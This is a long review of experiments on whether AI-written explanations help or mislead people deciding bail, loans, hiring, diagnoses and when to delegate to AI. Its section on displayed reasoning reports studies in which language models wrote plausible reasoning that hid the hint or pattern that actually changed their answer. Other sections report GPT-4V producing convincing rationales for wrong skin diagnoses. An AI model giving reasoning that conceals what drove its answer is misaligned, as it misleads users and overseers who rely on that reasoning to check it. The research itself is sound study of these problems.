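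The trial varied whether the judge received the score, but not whether the score came with an explanation. The score was already fairly easy to understand because it comes from a published points formula based on the defendant's age, current charge and record. This readable formula did not make the score influential. It is unknown whether the judge would have used an opaque score differently.

Mistakes in bail decisions are also hard to count, because an error is visible when a released defendant commits a crime but not when a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Imai and colleagues therefore had to estimate how defendants would have behaved under the decision the judge did not make. An explanation that encouraged judges to detain more people could appear to reduce errors simply because it replaced mistaken releases with mistaken detentions that nobody could observe.

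*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that Imai's team also tested whether seeing scores for some defendants affected the judge's decisions about others. They found no sign that it did, but said their test might have been too weak to detect an effect. If the judge had learned from the scores, she might have applied the same reasoning to defendants whose scores she did not see, which would make the scores look less influential than they were.

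### Lenders and recruiters

Researchers have often studied lending and hiring using members of the public in place of professionals. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked crowdworkers to predict whether loan applicants would repay and whether defendants would break the conditions of their release. The participants saw a risk assessment in several formats, one of which included an explanation.

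Some formats improved the predictions. But in every format, participants failed to judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. They also used it in biased ways. The failures were similar in lending and bail, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one subject, although loan officers might do better with files like those they handle every day.

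For hiring, the nearest evidence concerns guessing people's occupations from short biographies. Recruiting software might do something similar to match candidates with jobs. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) explained an AI's predictions by highlighting words in the biographies. Some participants saw highlights on words related to the job, and others on words that revealed gender.

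The highlights changed how fair the AI seemed, and people who thought it less fair overrode it more often. But the highlights did not help people tell its correct predictions from its mistakes. When gendered words were highlighted, people tended to reverse predictions that matched gender stereotypes, whether or not those predictions were right. They tended to leave stereotyped mistakes in place when the highlights fell on job-related words.

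Suppose a recruiter's software rates a woman as unsuited to an engineering job and highlights "her" and "mother" in her application to explain its rating. The recruiter will probably object, which might lead to a fairer shortlist without making the recruiter any better at judging engineers. If the software highlights "part-time" instead, the recruiter may accept the rating, even if the software has used part-time work as a stand-in for gender. The explanation could then make a biased system harder to challenge.

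### Expertise, stakes and harm

Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice, but not enough to depend on. Nagendran and colleagues cite research in which specialists rejected bad advice on X-rays considerably more often than other doctors, but still sometimes accepted it. In another study they cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with an AI's wrong advice about a skin problem. In their own study of intensive care doctors, years of experience made little difference to how closely the doctors followed the AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on such professionals to notice when a system is wrong.

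Patients have even less information for judging an AI's advice. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*, showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a less familiar inflammation of the arteries. The type of explanation made no clear difference to trust for either disease. They suggest that explanations matter more when people know little about a disease, but their evidence is weak. They also did not measure whether anyone would have followed the chatbot's advice.

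The studies of professionals also differ in how much was at stake.

| Setting | Who decided | Were the cases live? | Did researchers vary the explanation? | Did they measure what happened to the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and prescribing | Doctors and other clinicians | No, they used case descriptions, images or simulations | Yes, in most | No |
| Trust in a bail model | People with relevant expertise | No | Yes | No |
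| Pretrial risk scores in Wisconsin | A judge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loan repayment | Crowdworkers | No | Yes | No |
| Occupations from biographies | Members of the public | No | Yes | No |

None of these experiments tested different explanations in live decisions and recorded who was harmed. This is partly for ethical reasons, since no hospital could let researchers give doctors deliberately biased advice about real patients. Simulations can closely resemble real hospital work. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined a mannequin, and a researcher playing the nurse asked them for a prescription. But accepting unsafe advice in a simulation harms nobody, and doctors may be more careful, or more hurried, with real patients.

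Researchers could ethically compare explained and unexplained advice from software that a hospital already uses, but they don't always do so. In December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in China began using an AI that recommends and explains insulin doses. To find out what the explanations added, the AI's developers gave eight clinicians the records of 40 patients and compared the clinicians' doses with those of an expert panel (*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*). That comparison can show whether the clinicians agreed more closely with the experts, but not whether any patient's blood sugar became dangerously low.

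A measure of harm would also have to cover more than a doctor's first encounter with the software. Wang and Baiocchi found 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and only 51 took account of how people change as they keep using an algorithm. They divide its overall effect into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in someone's performance when they first get the algorithm's help. The habituation effect is the further change once they are used to it. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 scans in 100 correctly on her own and 76 on her first day with the software, an immediate effect of 6 points. A year later she has stopped checking its output and gets only 72 right with its help. The habituation effect is minus 4 points, and the overall effect is 2. If the software then breaks down and she gets 67 right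 without it, her unaided accuracy has also fallen by 3 points.

Nearly all the evidence on how explanations affect professionals comes from their first day of using them. Over a year, the doctor might learn from feedback, as Berger and his colleagues hope, and make more than 76 correct diagnoses. She might also get so used to the red patches that she stops looking at the rest of the scan.

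## What happens when the AI writes its own justification?

People can read a written explanation without the training that a heat map requires. When a language model writes reasons for its advice, people tend to follow the advice more often, and in most experiments they do so whether it is right or wrong. Written reasons have improved decisions mainly when readers could check them against something else, such as a passage of text or their own medical training.

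### A case for either answer

Suppose a man photographs a mole on his back and asks a chatbot whether it is melanoma. If the chatbot answers yes, it might add that one half of the mole does not match the other, that the edge is uneven and that the brown is darker in places. If it answers no, it might add that the mole is small, mostly one colour and smooth around most of its border. All six statements could be true of the same mole, but the man would see only the three that support the answer he got.

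For their experiment in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained their own model to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. They then sent each photograph and the model's diagnosis, right or wrong, to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. Haduong and Smith had used ChatGPT in the same way to justify another classifier's labels for hotel reviews.

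In one case, GPT-4V explained a diagnosis of melanoma for a photograph that showed an unusual, harmless mole. Its explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half", and asymmetry is one of the signs dermatologists look for. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented signs but often cited ambiguous ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A reader who looked for false statements would therefore have found few. If a wrong diagnosis gets as good a rationale as a right one, reading the rationale barely helps someone judge whether the diagnosis is right.

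### Lay people and doctors diagnosing skin conditions

The experiment appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department. In the first of its two parts, 623 people without medical training judged 12 photographs each as showing either melanoma or a harmless mole. Half the photographs in the pool showed melanomas. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten of each person's 12.

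Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and the researchers randomly assigned what came with it. One group saw only the AI's confidence, and each of the other groups got a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or GPT-4V's written reasons. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows each group's change in percentage points.

| What came with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
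|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 8.6 better | 14.6 worse | 4.8 better |
| Heat map | 9.5 better | 15.3 worse | 5.5 better |
| Similar images | 10.9 better | 17.0 worse | 6.3 better |
| Written reasons | 13.4 better | 21.1 worse | 7.7 better |

Written reasons helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, as would happen if they simply made people more willing to agree. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) presented the study as evidence that explanations may sometimes do more harm than good. Yet the lay participants given written reasons improved the most overall, because the AI was right five times out of six.

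With a less accurate AI, the result would reverse. Compared with a bare prediction, written reasons raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written reasons would lower people's overall accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). A patient who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom seldom knows whether the chatbot is more accurate than that. The 58% figure is rough, because the overall differences between the four groups could be due to chance. The additional harm from written reasons when the AI was wrong was only just statistically significant.

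Most of the overall gain came from people recognising harmless moles, which spares them worry and a needless appointment. They became only slightly better at recognising melanomas, where a mistake could be fatal.

Lay people did not seem to respond to the quality of the reasons. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how well it supported the diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people given written reasons still followed its advice, and did about 12 points better than people given heat maps and 9 points better than people given similar images. Zewe's MIT news report on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Xu and colleagues suggest that a written explanation gives readers a complete account, whereas a heat map leaves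 them some interpreting to do. A phrase such as "irregular border" may also change what people see when they look at the mole again.

The second part of the experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw photographs of 34 skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with written reasons raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever came with them.

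The physicians were nearly always wrong to begin with, so following the AI's mistakes could barely lower their accuracy. For example, a physician who mistakes Lyme disease for psoriasis could switch to the AI's wrong suggestion of eczema without lowering her score. The lay participants began at about 70% accuracy, so any tendency to follow bad advice was much easier to see. The physicians' scores are therefore weak evidence for Columbia DBMI's description of their expertise as a firewall against the AI's mistakes.

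The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise helped. But expertise did not protect the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's experiment from biased advice, and their accuracy started far higher, so it had further to fall.

Written reasons made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they had no AI. Accuracy scores don't measure this benefit, which can help a doctor decide which patients to refer to a specialist. When the AI was wrong, however, written reasons made lay people's confidence a worse guide.

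The physicians' resistance may also depend on forming an opinion first. Half the participants answered before they saw the AI's prediction and half afterwards. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who read written reasons, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's prediction came first. But the 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to roughly four people. Final accuracy over all the images was about the same in either order.

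Xu and colleagues also report that deferential people had been less accurate without AI. Among lay participants, their accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but their definition of deferential partly guarantees the accuracy gap, because it includes anyone who misdiagnosed both images the AI got wrong, even people who were just bad at the task.

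The experiments were run in 2024 with GPT-4V, a model that is now old, and its instructions discouraged any expression of doubt. A chatbot that hedged might mislead fewer people. Still, *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports the same pattern among 257 medical students who were paid for accuracy over 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

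### Persuasive reasons to reject an idea

The experiment with 228 evaluators that Wright described took place in a real competition, the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge run by MIT Solve. The evaluators decided which of 48 proposals should go forward. GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each one. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with written reasons.

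Wright calls the evaluators experienced, but 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners who were not experts, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute and *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an early working paper on the experiment. The researchers judged the decisions against an independent expert benchmark, according to an abstract published by TECHNIS, which runs webinars on technological innovation. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, says that four experts provided the benchmark.

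Recommendations alone brought the evaluators' decisions closer to the experts', but recommendations with written reasons did not, even though people followed them more. Okoone reports that evaluators without AI made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% in both groups that saw its recommendations. Most of the rise in agreement therefore came from seeing a recommendation at all. The main effect of the written reasons was to make people especially likely to accept a recommendation to reject.

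As a result, evaluators passed fewer weak proposals but rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. An overall accuracy score can hide this tradeoff. Suppose a screener reads 100 proposals. With bare recommendations, she wrongly passes 15 and wrongly rejects 10. With written reasons, she wrongly passes 10 and wrongly rejects 15. She makes 25 mistakes either way, but with written reasons she rejects five more good proposals, and nobody will learn how those would have turned out.

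The researchers' explanation is that people give negative information more weight and feel safer rejecting an uncertain idea than backing it. Any proposal has some flaw, and GPT-4 could describe it well. Evaluators then made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for recognizing a wrong recommendation and going against it. According to the paper Wright quotes, the narratives worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

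The judgement of four experts is a weaker standard than a biopsy, so a screener who disagreed with them about a health project may have been right. The experiment can't show which of the rejected ideas would have succeeded, but it found that written reasons moved screeners away from the experts' judgement specifically on the proposals where GPT-4 disagreed with them.

The researchers suggest testing systems that give reasons for both passing and rejecting a proposal, disclose when the model is uncertain, or openly invite disagreement. They don't recommend removing explanations. They also think reasons that make people more cautious could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where missing a problem may do more harm than a false alarm. That depends on who is harmed, since a false alarm about fraud can leave an innocent customer with a frozen account.

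Other work suggests that better writing would not solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the AI's explanations were. The explanations made people rely on the AI's predictions somewhat more but did not substantially change accuracy at any level of persuasiveness. There were early signs that the most persuasive ones made decisions worse. *From Text to Trust* (2025) had a language model analyse how each fact about a case might have contributed to another AI's recommendation. This did not significantly improve people's decisions, whether they saw the analysis all at once or one fact at a time.

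### When written reasons improved decisions

The clearest success is still Cohen's experiment with law school questions, in which students could check ChatGPT-5's rationales against the text of each question. The man with the mole can compare the chatbot's reasons with his photograph, but he doesn't know how uneven a mole's edge has to be to cause concern.

Experts can sometimes check an AI's explanation against what they already know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how different formats of AI-written explanation affected physicians' diagnoses. Their 2025 preprint reported that radiologists who read a model's step-by-step reasoning were about 7 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. A comparison of several possible diagnoses brought no such gain. Step-by-step reasoning includes specific findings and the conclusions drawn from them, so a radiologist has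 more places to notice a mistake.

Reasons can also be more useful when they come from the system that made the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists with an AI that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Chanda's team had found a gain of less than one point from explanations of this type, so the benefit is probably real but small.

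Written reasons may not help even when the reader is an expert or the question can be checked. They helped the physicians in Xu's study no more than a prediction alone did. The physicians had only a single photograph, without the history or examination they would usually use to test a diagnosis.

### What displayed reasoning leaves out

In several of these experiments, a language model justified an answer that another system had chosen. A chatbot might seem better able to give the real reasons for its own answer, and many models now show a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers have tested whether that reasoning mentions what changed the answer.

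*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. When the correct answer to every example was option A, the models chose A more often, even if it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. The displayed reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

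Patients often give chatbots hints like these. Suppose the man with the mole adds that his sister, a nurse, thinks it is nothing. The chatbot answers that the mole looks harmless, citing its even colour and smooth border. He now believes that two advisers have independently reached the same view. But if his sister's opinion determined the chatbot's answer, the chatbot has only repeated her view, and he could not tell that from the response.

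Later work suggests that a model's displayed reasoning is more informative on difficult problems. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the research organisation METR (2025) made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them. The displayed reasoning then nearly always showed that it had done so. This is encouraging for engineers who read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing. It helps a patient less, because a model can use a simple hint, such as a relative's opinion, without writing anything down. All these results concern particular models, and newer ones may do better or worse. Omissions matter less, as Fok and Weld argue, if the reader can verify the answer directly.

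### Sources, contradictions and doubt

It may help to give people something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched people answer factual questions with a language model's help to see which features of its responses affected them. They then varied those features separately in an experiment with 308 participants. Supporting details made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

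A source helps because the reader can check the chatbot's answer against something the chatbot didn't write. But a source can also reassure someone who never opens it, and some sources don't exist, like most of the cases in the memo that the federal judge's law clerk requested from an AI. Factual questions are also the easiest to look up. The man can't learn from a web page whether his own mole is cancerous, though he might learn from a good one which changes he should see a doctor about.

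Contradictions in AI responses have helped readers notice errors, though no one intended them to. If a response gives two different dates for the same event, the reader can tell that at least one is wrong. As models become more consistent, their responses will contradict themselves less often, even when the answer is wrong. A developer who makes the text more consistent without making the answers more accurate would remove one of the few signs of error that a lay person can spot. Readers can still find some contradictions by asking the same question in two separate conversations and comparing the answers.

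Chatbots could also express doubt more accurately. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) measured the "calibration gap", the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the probability the model assigned to them. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

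The researchers then changed the wording to match the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that a doubtful answer came with a phrase such as "I am not sure". People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is what an explanation is supposed to achieve. Similarly, Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good medical chatbot should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer.

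The method depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. If a model assigns 95% to a wrong diagnosis, wording that matches its confidence will make the mistake more convincing. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer a chatbot that sounds sure, since users may switch to a rival that does. Expressing doubt helps only people who can act on it. A physician who reads "I am not sure" can order a biopsy, but a patient who turned to the chatbot because he couldn't get an appointment may have nobody else to ask.

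## What helps people decide whether to consult AI at all?

To decide whether to ask an AI about a case, a person needs to know whether it is likely to do better than she would on cases of that kind. Test results and training can help her judge this before the first case. She sees an explanation of the AI's answer only after she has asked, but it may teach her something for next time, as DARPA hoped explanations would teach its test operator between missions.

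### When asking pays

Suppose the chest X-ray software is right about 90% of common conditions but only 55% of rare ones, while the doctor is right about 75% of both. Of every 100 scans, 80 show a common condition and 20 a rare one. The table shows how many she would diagnose correctly under three policies.

| Policy | Common conditions (80) | Rare conditions (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask the software | 60 | 15 | 75 |
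| Always ask, and follow the answer | 72 | 11 | 83 |
| Ask only about common conditions, and follow the answer | 72 | 15 | 87 |

If the doctor knows only that the software scores 83 and she scores 75, she should always follow it. If she also knows where it is weak, she can make four more correct diagnoses.

But she has to recognise a rare condition before she has diagnosed it. Each common case she mistakes for a rare one reduces her expected number of correct diagnoses by 0.15, so about 27 such mistakes would cancel the gain. She would find it easier to use categories she can identify in advance, such as children or patients who have had lung surgery.

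People find an answer hard to ignore once they have seen it, as Jabbour's clinicians did with biased advice, so the doctor can't count on asking about every scan and ignoring the answers about rare conditions. Suppose she adopts the software's answer in 60% of their disagreements about rare conditions. If each scan is a yes-or-no question and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, her accuracy on these scans falls from 75% to 63%. She also learns little when they agree, since the chance that she is right rises only from 75% to 79%.

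The tasks an AI does well may not be the ones people find easy. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) calls the uneven boundary of an AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" and suggests that delegation helps specifically on tasks that suit the AI's strengths. A person therefore can't assume that software that handles difficult scans well will also handle simple ones.

### People misjudge what they know

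Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested how well people choose which cases to hand to an AI. Their 2019 working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, describes the experiments in detail. In the first experiment, 449 crowdworkers labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each and earning five cents per correct answer.

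Some participants could click a button to leave a photograph to the AI. They had to decide knowing that the AI was right 77% of the time, but without seeing its answers. The researchers also tested the reverse, in which the AI passed photographs to people.

| Who labelled the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
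| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

People were about two percentage points more accurate when they could delegate photographs to the AI, but the difference could be due to chance. They would have been even more accurate if they had left every photograph to the AI. The AI delegated far better, by giving people any photograph for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The pair's accuracy was then close to the 89.9% they would have reached if every photograph had gone to whichever of them could label it correctly.

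The AI's success comes from a simulation. The people in that group labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers later worked out which of their answers the AI would have used. People given only the photographs that were too hard for the AI might have tired or lost interest.

To find out why people delegated badly, the researchers asked another 453 crowdworkers to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They advised one group to delegate a photograph to the AI unless their certainty was 4. This group delegated 34% of photographs, compared with 13% for people without the advice, but was only slightly more accurate (76.7% compared with 74.8%). For a third group, the computer applied the rule automatically, and accuracy reached 77.5%. So even with a sensible rule, people did about as well as the AI alone.

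Fügener and colleagues blame a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people did not know what they knew. Participants' certainty ratings were somewhat informative. In the group without advice, people were right about 87% of the photographs they kept and felt sure of, compared with 43% of those they kept and felt least sure of. But among the photographs that most people found difficult, average certainty had no clear relationship to how many people got each one right. People therefore had little idea which of the hard photographs to delegate.

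In a later experiment with 289 people, feedback did not help. One group saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each photograph. It delegated 12.4% of the time, and the group without feedback delegated 12.0%. Both groups got just over half the photographs right, well below the earlier participants' accuracy, and may have been paying less attention than those participants. A radiologist who has seen years of biopsy results might know her limits better, although Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved this kind of self-knowledge.

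Other influences on delegation also depend on how people judge their own ability. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites research suggesting that people who doubt their ability may delegate too much, even when their expertise would have helped. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports a finding by Pinski and colleagues that people who understand AI better delegate more in line with their own assessments. That helps only if the assessments are right. Fügener's participants already delegated the photographs that felt hardest to them, but gained little from doing so.

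### Teaching people where a system fails

If people can't judge their own ability, they might still learn the AI's weaknesses. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach 50 crowdworkers when to leave a question about a Wikipedia passage to an AI. The researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some topics, such as music or films, and always wrong on others.

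Participants first worked through nine examples, which an algorithm had selected to represent different topics. After each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, along with two related questions and a list of words typical of the topic. They then wrote a rule for themselves about when to rely on the AI. In the test, they could read their rules, and for each of 15 questions they either answered it themselves or pressed a button to let the AI answer. As in Fügener's experiments, they did not see the AI's answer before choosing.

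A second group of 50 got examples selected with LIME, but not the related questions or the list of words. A third group got no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

| Group | All answers | Answers people gave themselves | Answers they left to the AI |
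|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching, but saw the AI's answer | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Taught with the new method | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Taught with LIME | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |

The new teaching method did not improve the overall score. It made people better at recognising when to answer for themselves, but the answers to the questions they delegated were worse. However, the untaught group had an advantage, because they could check the AI's answer against the passage. The taught participants matched that group's score without seeing any of the AI's answers, which is some evidence that they learned from the examples.

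Only 25 of the 50 people wrote the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. Those with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest. But they may have been more careful readers, who would have scored higher than the rest even without any teaching.

Even people with accurate rules often did not follow them. The AI was always right on its good topics, so if they had delegated only questions on those topics, every delegated answer would have been correct. Instead, their delegated answers scored only 53.4. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that some people delegated when they expected the AI to agree with them, because pressing a button was less work than selecting the answer in the passage.

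The researchers used a simulated AI because they could find only a few small areas of weakness in one of the best real models for this task. This is a problem for any training of this kind, because a hospital can easily teach its doctors that X-ray software is unreliable for children, but can't teach them much about mistakes scattered across many kinds of patient.

Mozannar and colleagues still think training on real cases has an advantage over explanations. An explanation of the AI's output doesn't reflect what the doctor knows, so she can't learn from it how much weight to give her own opinion. Training lets her compare the AI's results with her own.

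### Advice on request, or after a first judgement

Designers can also change when people see advice. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people swapped ingredients to lower a meal's carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. The study tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements and make people think. For example, a system may give advice only when people ask for it, or only after they have made their own decision.

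According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), such measures can reduce overreliance but make a system less convenient or satisfying to use. If a hospital let its doctors choose between designs, they might therefore pick one without these measures. The measures may also help some people more than others. In Buçinca's study, people who enjoy demanding mental work generally did better at the task, and found it less taxing, than people who don't. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between such groups in an experiment where 288 people judged loan applications.

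When an AI gives advice only on request, the person decides whether to consult it. If she asks whenever she feels unsure, her results will depend on how well she can tell which cases she would get wrong. Fügener's experiments suggest that people judge this poorly on hard cases, so a doctor may confidently misread a scan and never ask.

Making a judgement first gives people something to defend, which helps if the judgement is right. In Cohen and colleagues' study of students solving visual puzzles, each extra point of initial confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. But the students were fairly confident even though most of their first answers were wrong, so misplaced confidence probably accounts for much of their rejection of good advice. In Xu's study of physicians, answering first made no clear difference to final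 accuracy.

An AI can also help without giving an answer. Cau and Spano describe another nutrition study, by Gajos and Mamykina, in which people read an explanation with no recommendation before they decided. Those who enjoy demanding mental work learned more from this than others did. This design avoids the timing problem because people have no advice to accept or reject when they read the explanation.

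Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* reports a comparison of two kinds of AI help in a game. The AI either told players what to do or only prompted them to slow down and think. Both were better than no help. Telling players what to do improved the immediate move more, but prompting them to think also led to stronger play in the moves that followed.

The X-ray software could similarly mark a scan as needing a second look without naming a disease. A doctor with enough time might then find the cancer herself and keep up her skill at reading scans. For a patient who can't read an X-ray, the mark would mainly be a reason to consult someone who can.

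### Who wants an explanation, and who avoids one

Laws that require explanations to be available are based on the assumption that people will read them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this by letting people choose whether to see an AI's prediction and whether to see its explanation. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender making real loans of $10,000. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they considered two unemployed borrowers, one classed by the AI as low-risk and the other as high-risk. They could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat both equally.

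Some participants got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others got a dollar if the loan was repaid (Altiorem, *Preference for explainable AI*). The second bonus gave participants the same incentive as the lender. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the plan for the study, also varied what participants knew about the explanation in advance. Some got a hint that the AI might have used financial facts, and others that it might have used demographic ones.

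About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation. This difference in avoiding explanations was largest when people knew the explanation might involve race and gender. Altiorem reports a difference of 8.8 percentage points, and the Harvard account reports about 10.

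The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail (he planned to use whether their phone numbers were odd or even), so these participants weren't avoiding extra reading. The gap remained after he allowed for how accurate people expected the AI to be. He concludes that they preferred not to know whether the AI had marked down a borrower for being a woman or not being white, because if it had, they would have to choose between their bonus and their conscience.

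When explanations showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants who saw them were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally. In another part of the experiment, people could reduce the bonus of a participant who had accepted a biased recommendation. They set penalties 51% higher for participants who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the rating.

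This part of the research concerns fairness rather than accuracy. A participant who overrode the AI after reading the explanation had not necessarily found a wrong prediction, since the borrower might still have been more likely to default. But the results matter for decisions about consulting AI, because raising the financial stakes made people more eager to get the AI's advice and less willing to examine it. If a bank pays its loan officers by repayment rates, they might rarely open the explanations it provides.

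Chan's second experiment removed the conflict over fairness and tested how much people valued an explanation when they only wanted the right answer. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower, whom an AI had labelled high-risk, had repaid a loan. The borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants could pay to learn the main fact behind the label.

Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, planned to use a standard auction-like method to measure how much participants valued the explanation. Each participant names the most she would pay. The computer then draws a price at random, and she buys the explanation at that price if it is no higher than her limit. She has no reason to understate her limit, because it decides only whether she buys, not how much she pays.

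After naming a price, participants received a free note saying that the borrower had spent those two years on an accredited training course. In the data the AI had learned from, such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job. If the gap was the main reason for the label, the label was probably too harsh. If the label came from something else, such as a low income, the note gave no reason to doubt it. The note therefore made the explanation more useful, because participants could learn only from the explanation which of these was true.

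Yet the amount people would pay for it fell by 25.6% on average after they read the note. They may have felt the note had already told them what they needed to know. When Chan first walked people through the two possibilities, the amount rose by 23.7% instead.

Everyone named a price first without the note and then with it, so fading interest could explain some of the fall in price. But it can't explain the difference between the groups, because the people who got guidance followed the same order and raised their prices. Chan concludes that people fail to think through what they would do under each possible explanation.

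This result is more encouraging for explanations than most because it identifies a situation in which an explanation adds something that the answer alone cannot. The person has to know a relevant fact that the AI lacks, and the explanation has to show whether that fact matters. The result also means that asking users whether they want explanations is a poor way to find out whether they need them. The guidance was brief, and a bank could include it in loan officers' training. However, Chan's participants made a single prediction about a simple model, and a real officer would first have to notice that she knew something the AI didn't.

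### Track records, confidence scores and systems that abstain

The simplest alternative to an explanation is to tell people how accurate the AI has been in tests. In research that Cau and Spano review, people usually agreed with an AI more often when they read that its accuracy was high. One study found that stating a high accuracy helped people detect deceptive text about as much as highlighting the words that mattered. Another, on loan applications, found that stated accuracy did not significantly change reliance. Mozannar and colleagues add that the effect of stated accuracy on trust fades quickly once people have seen the AI at work.

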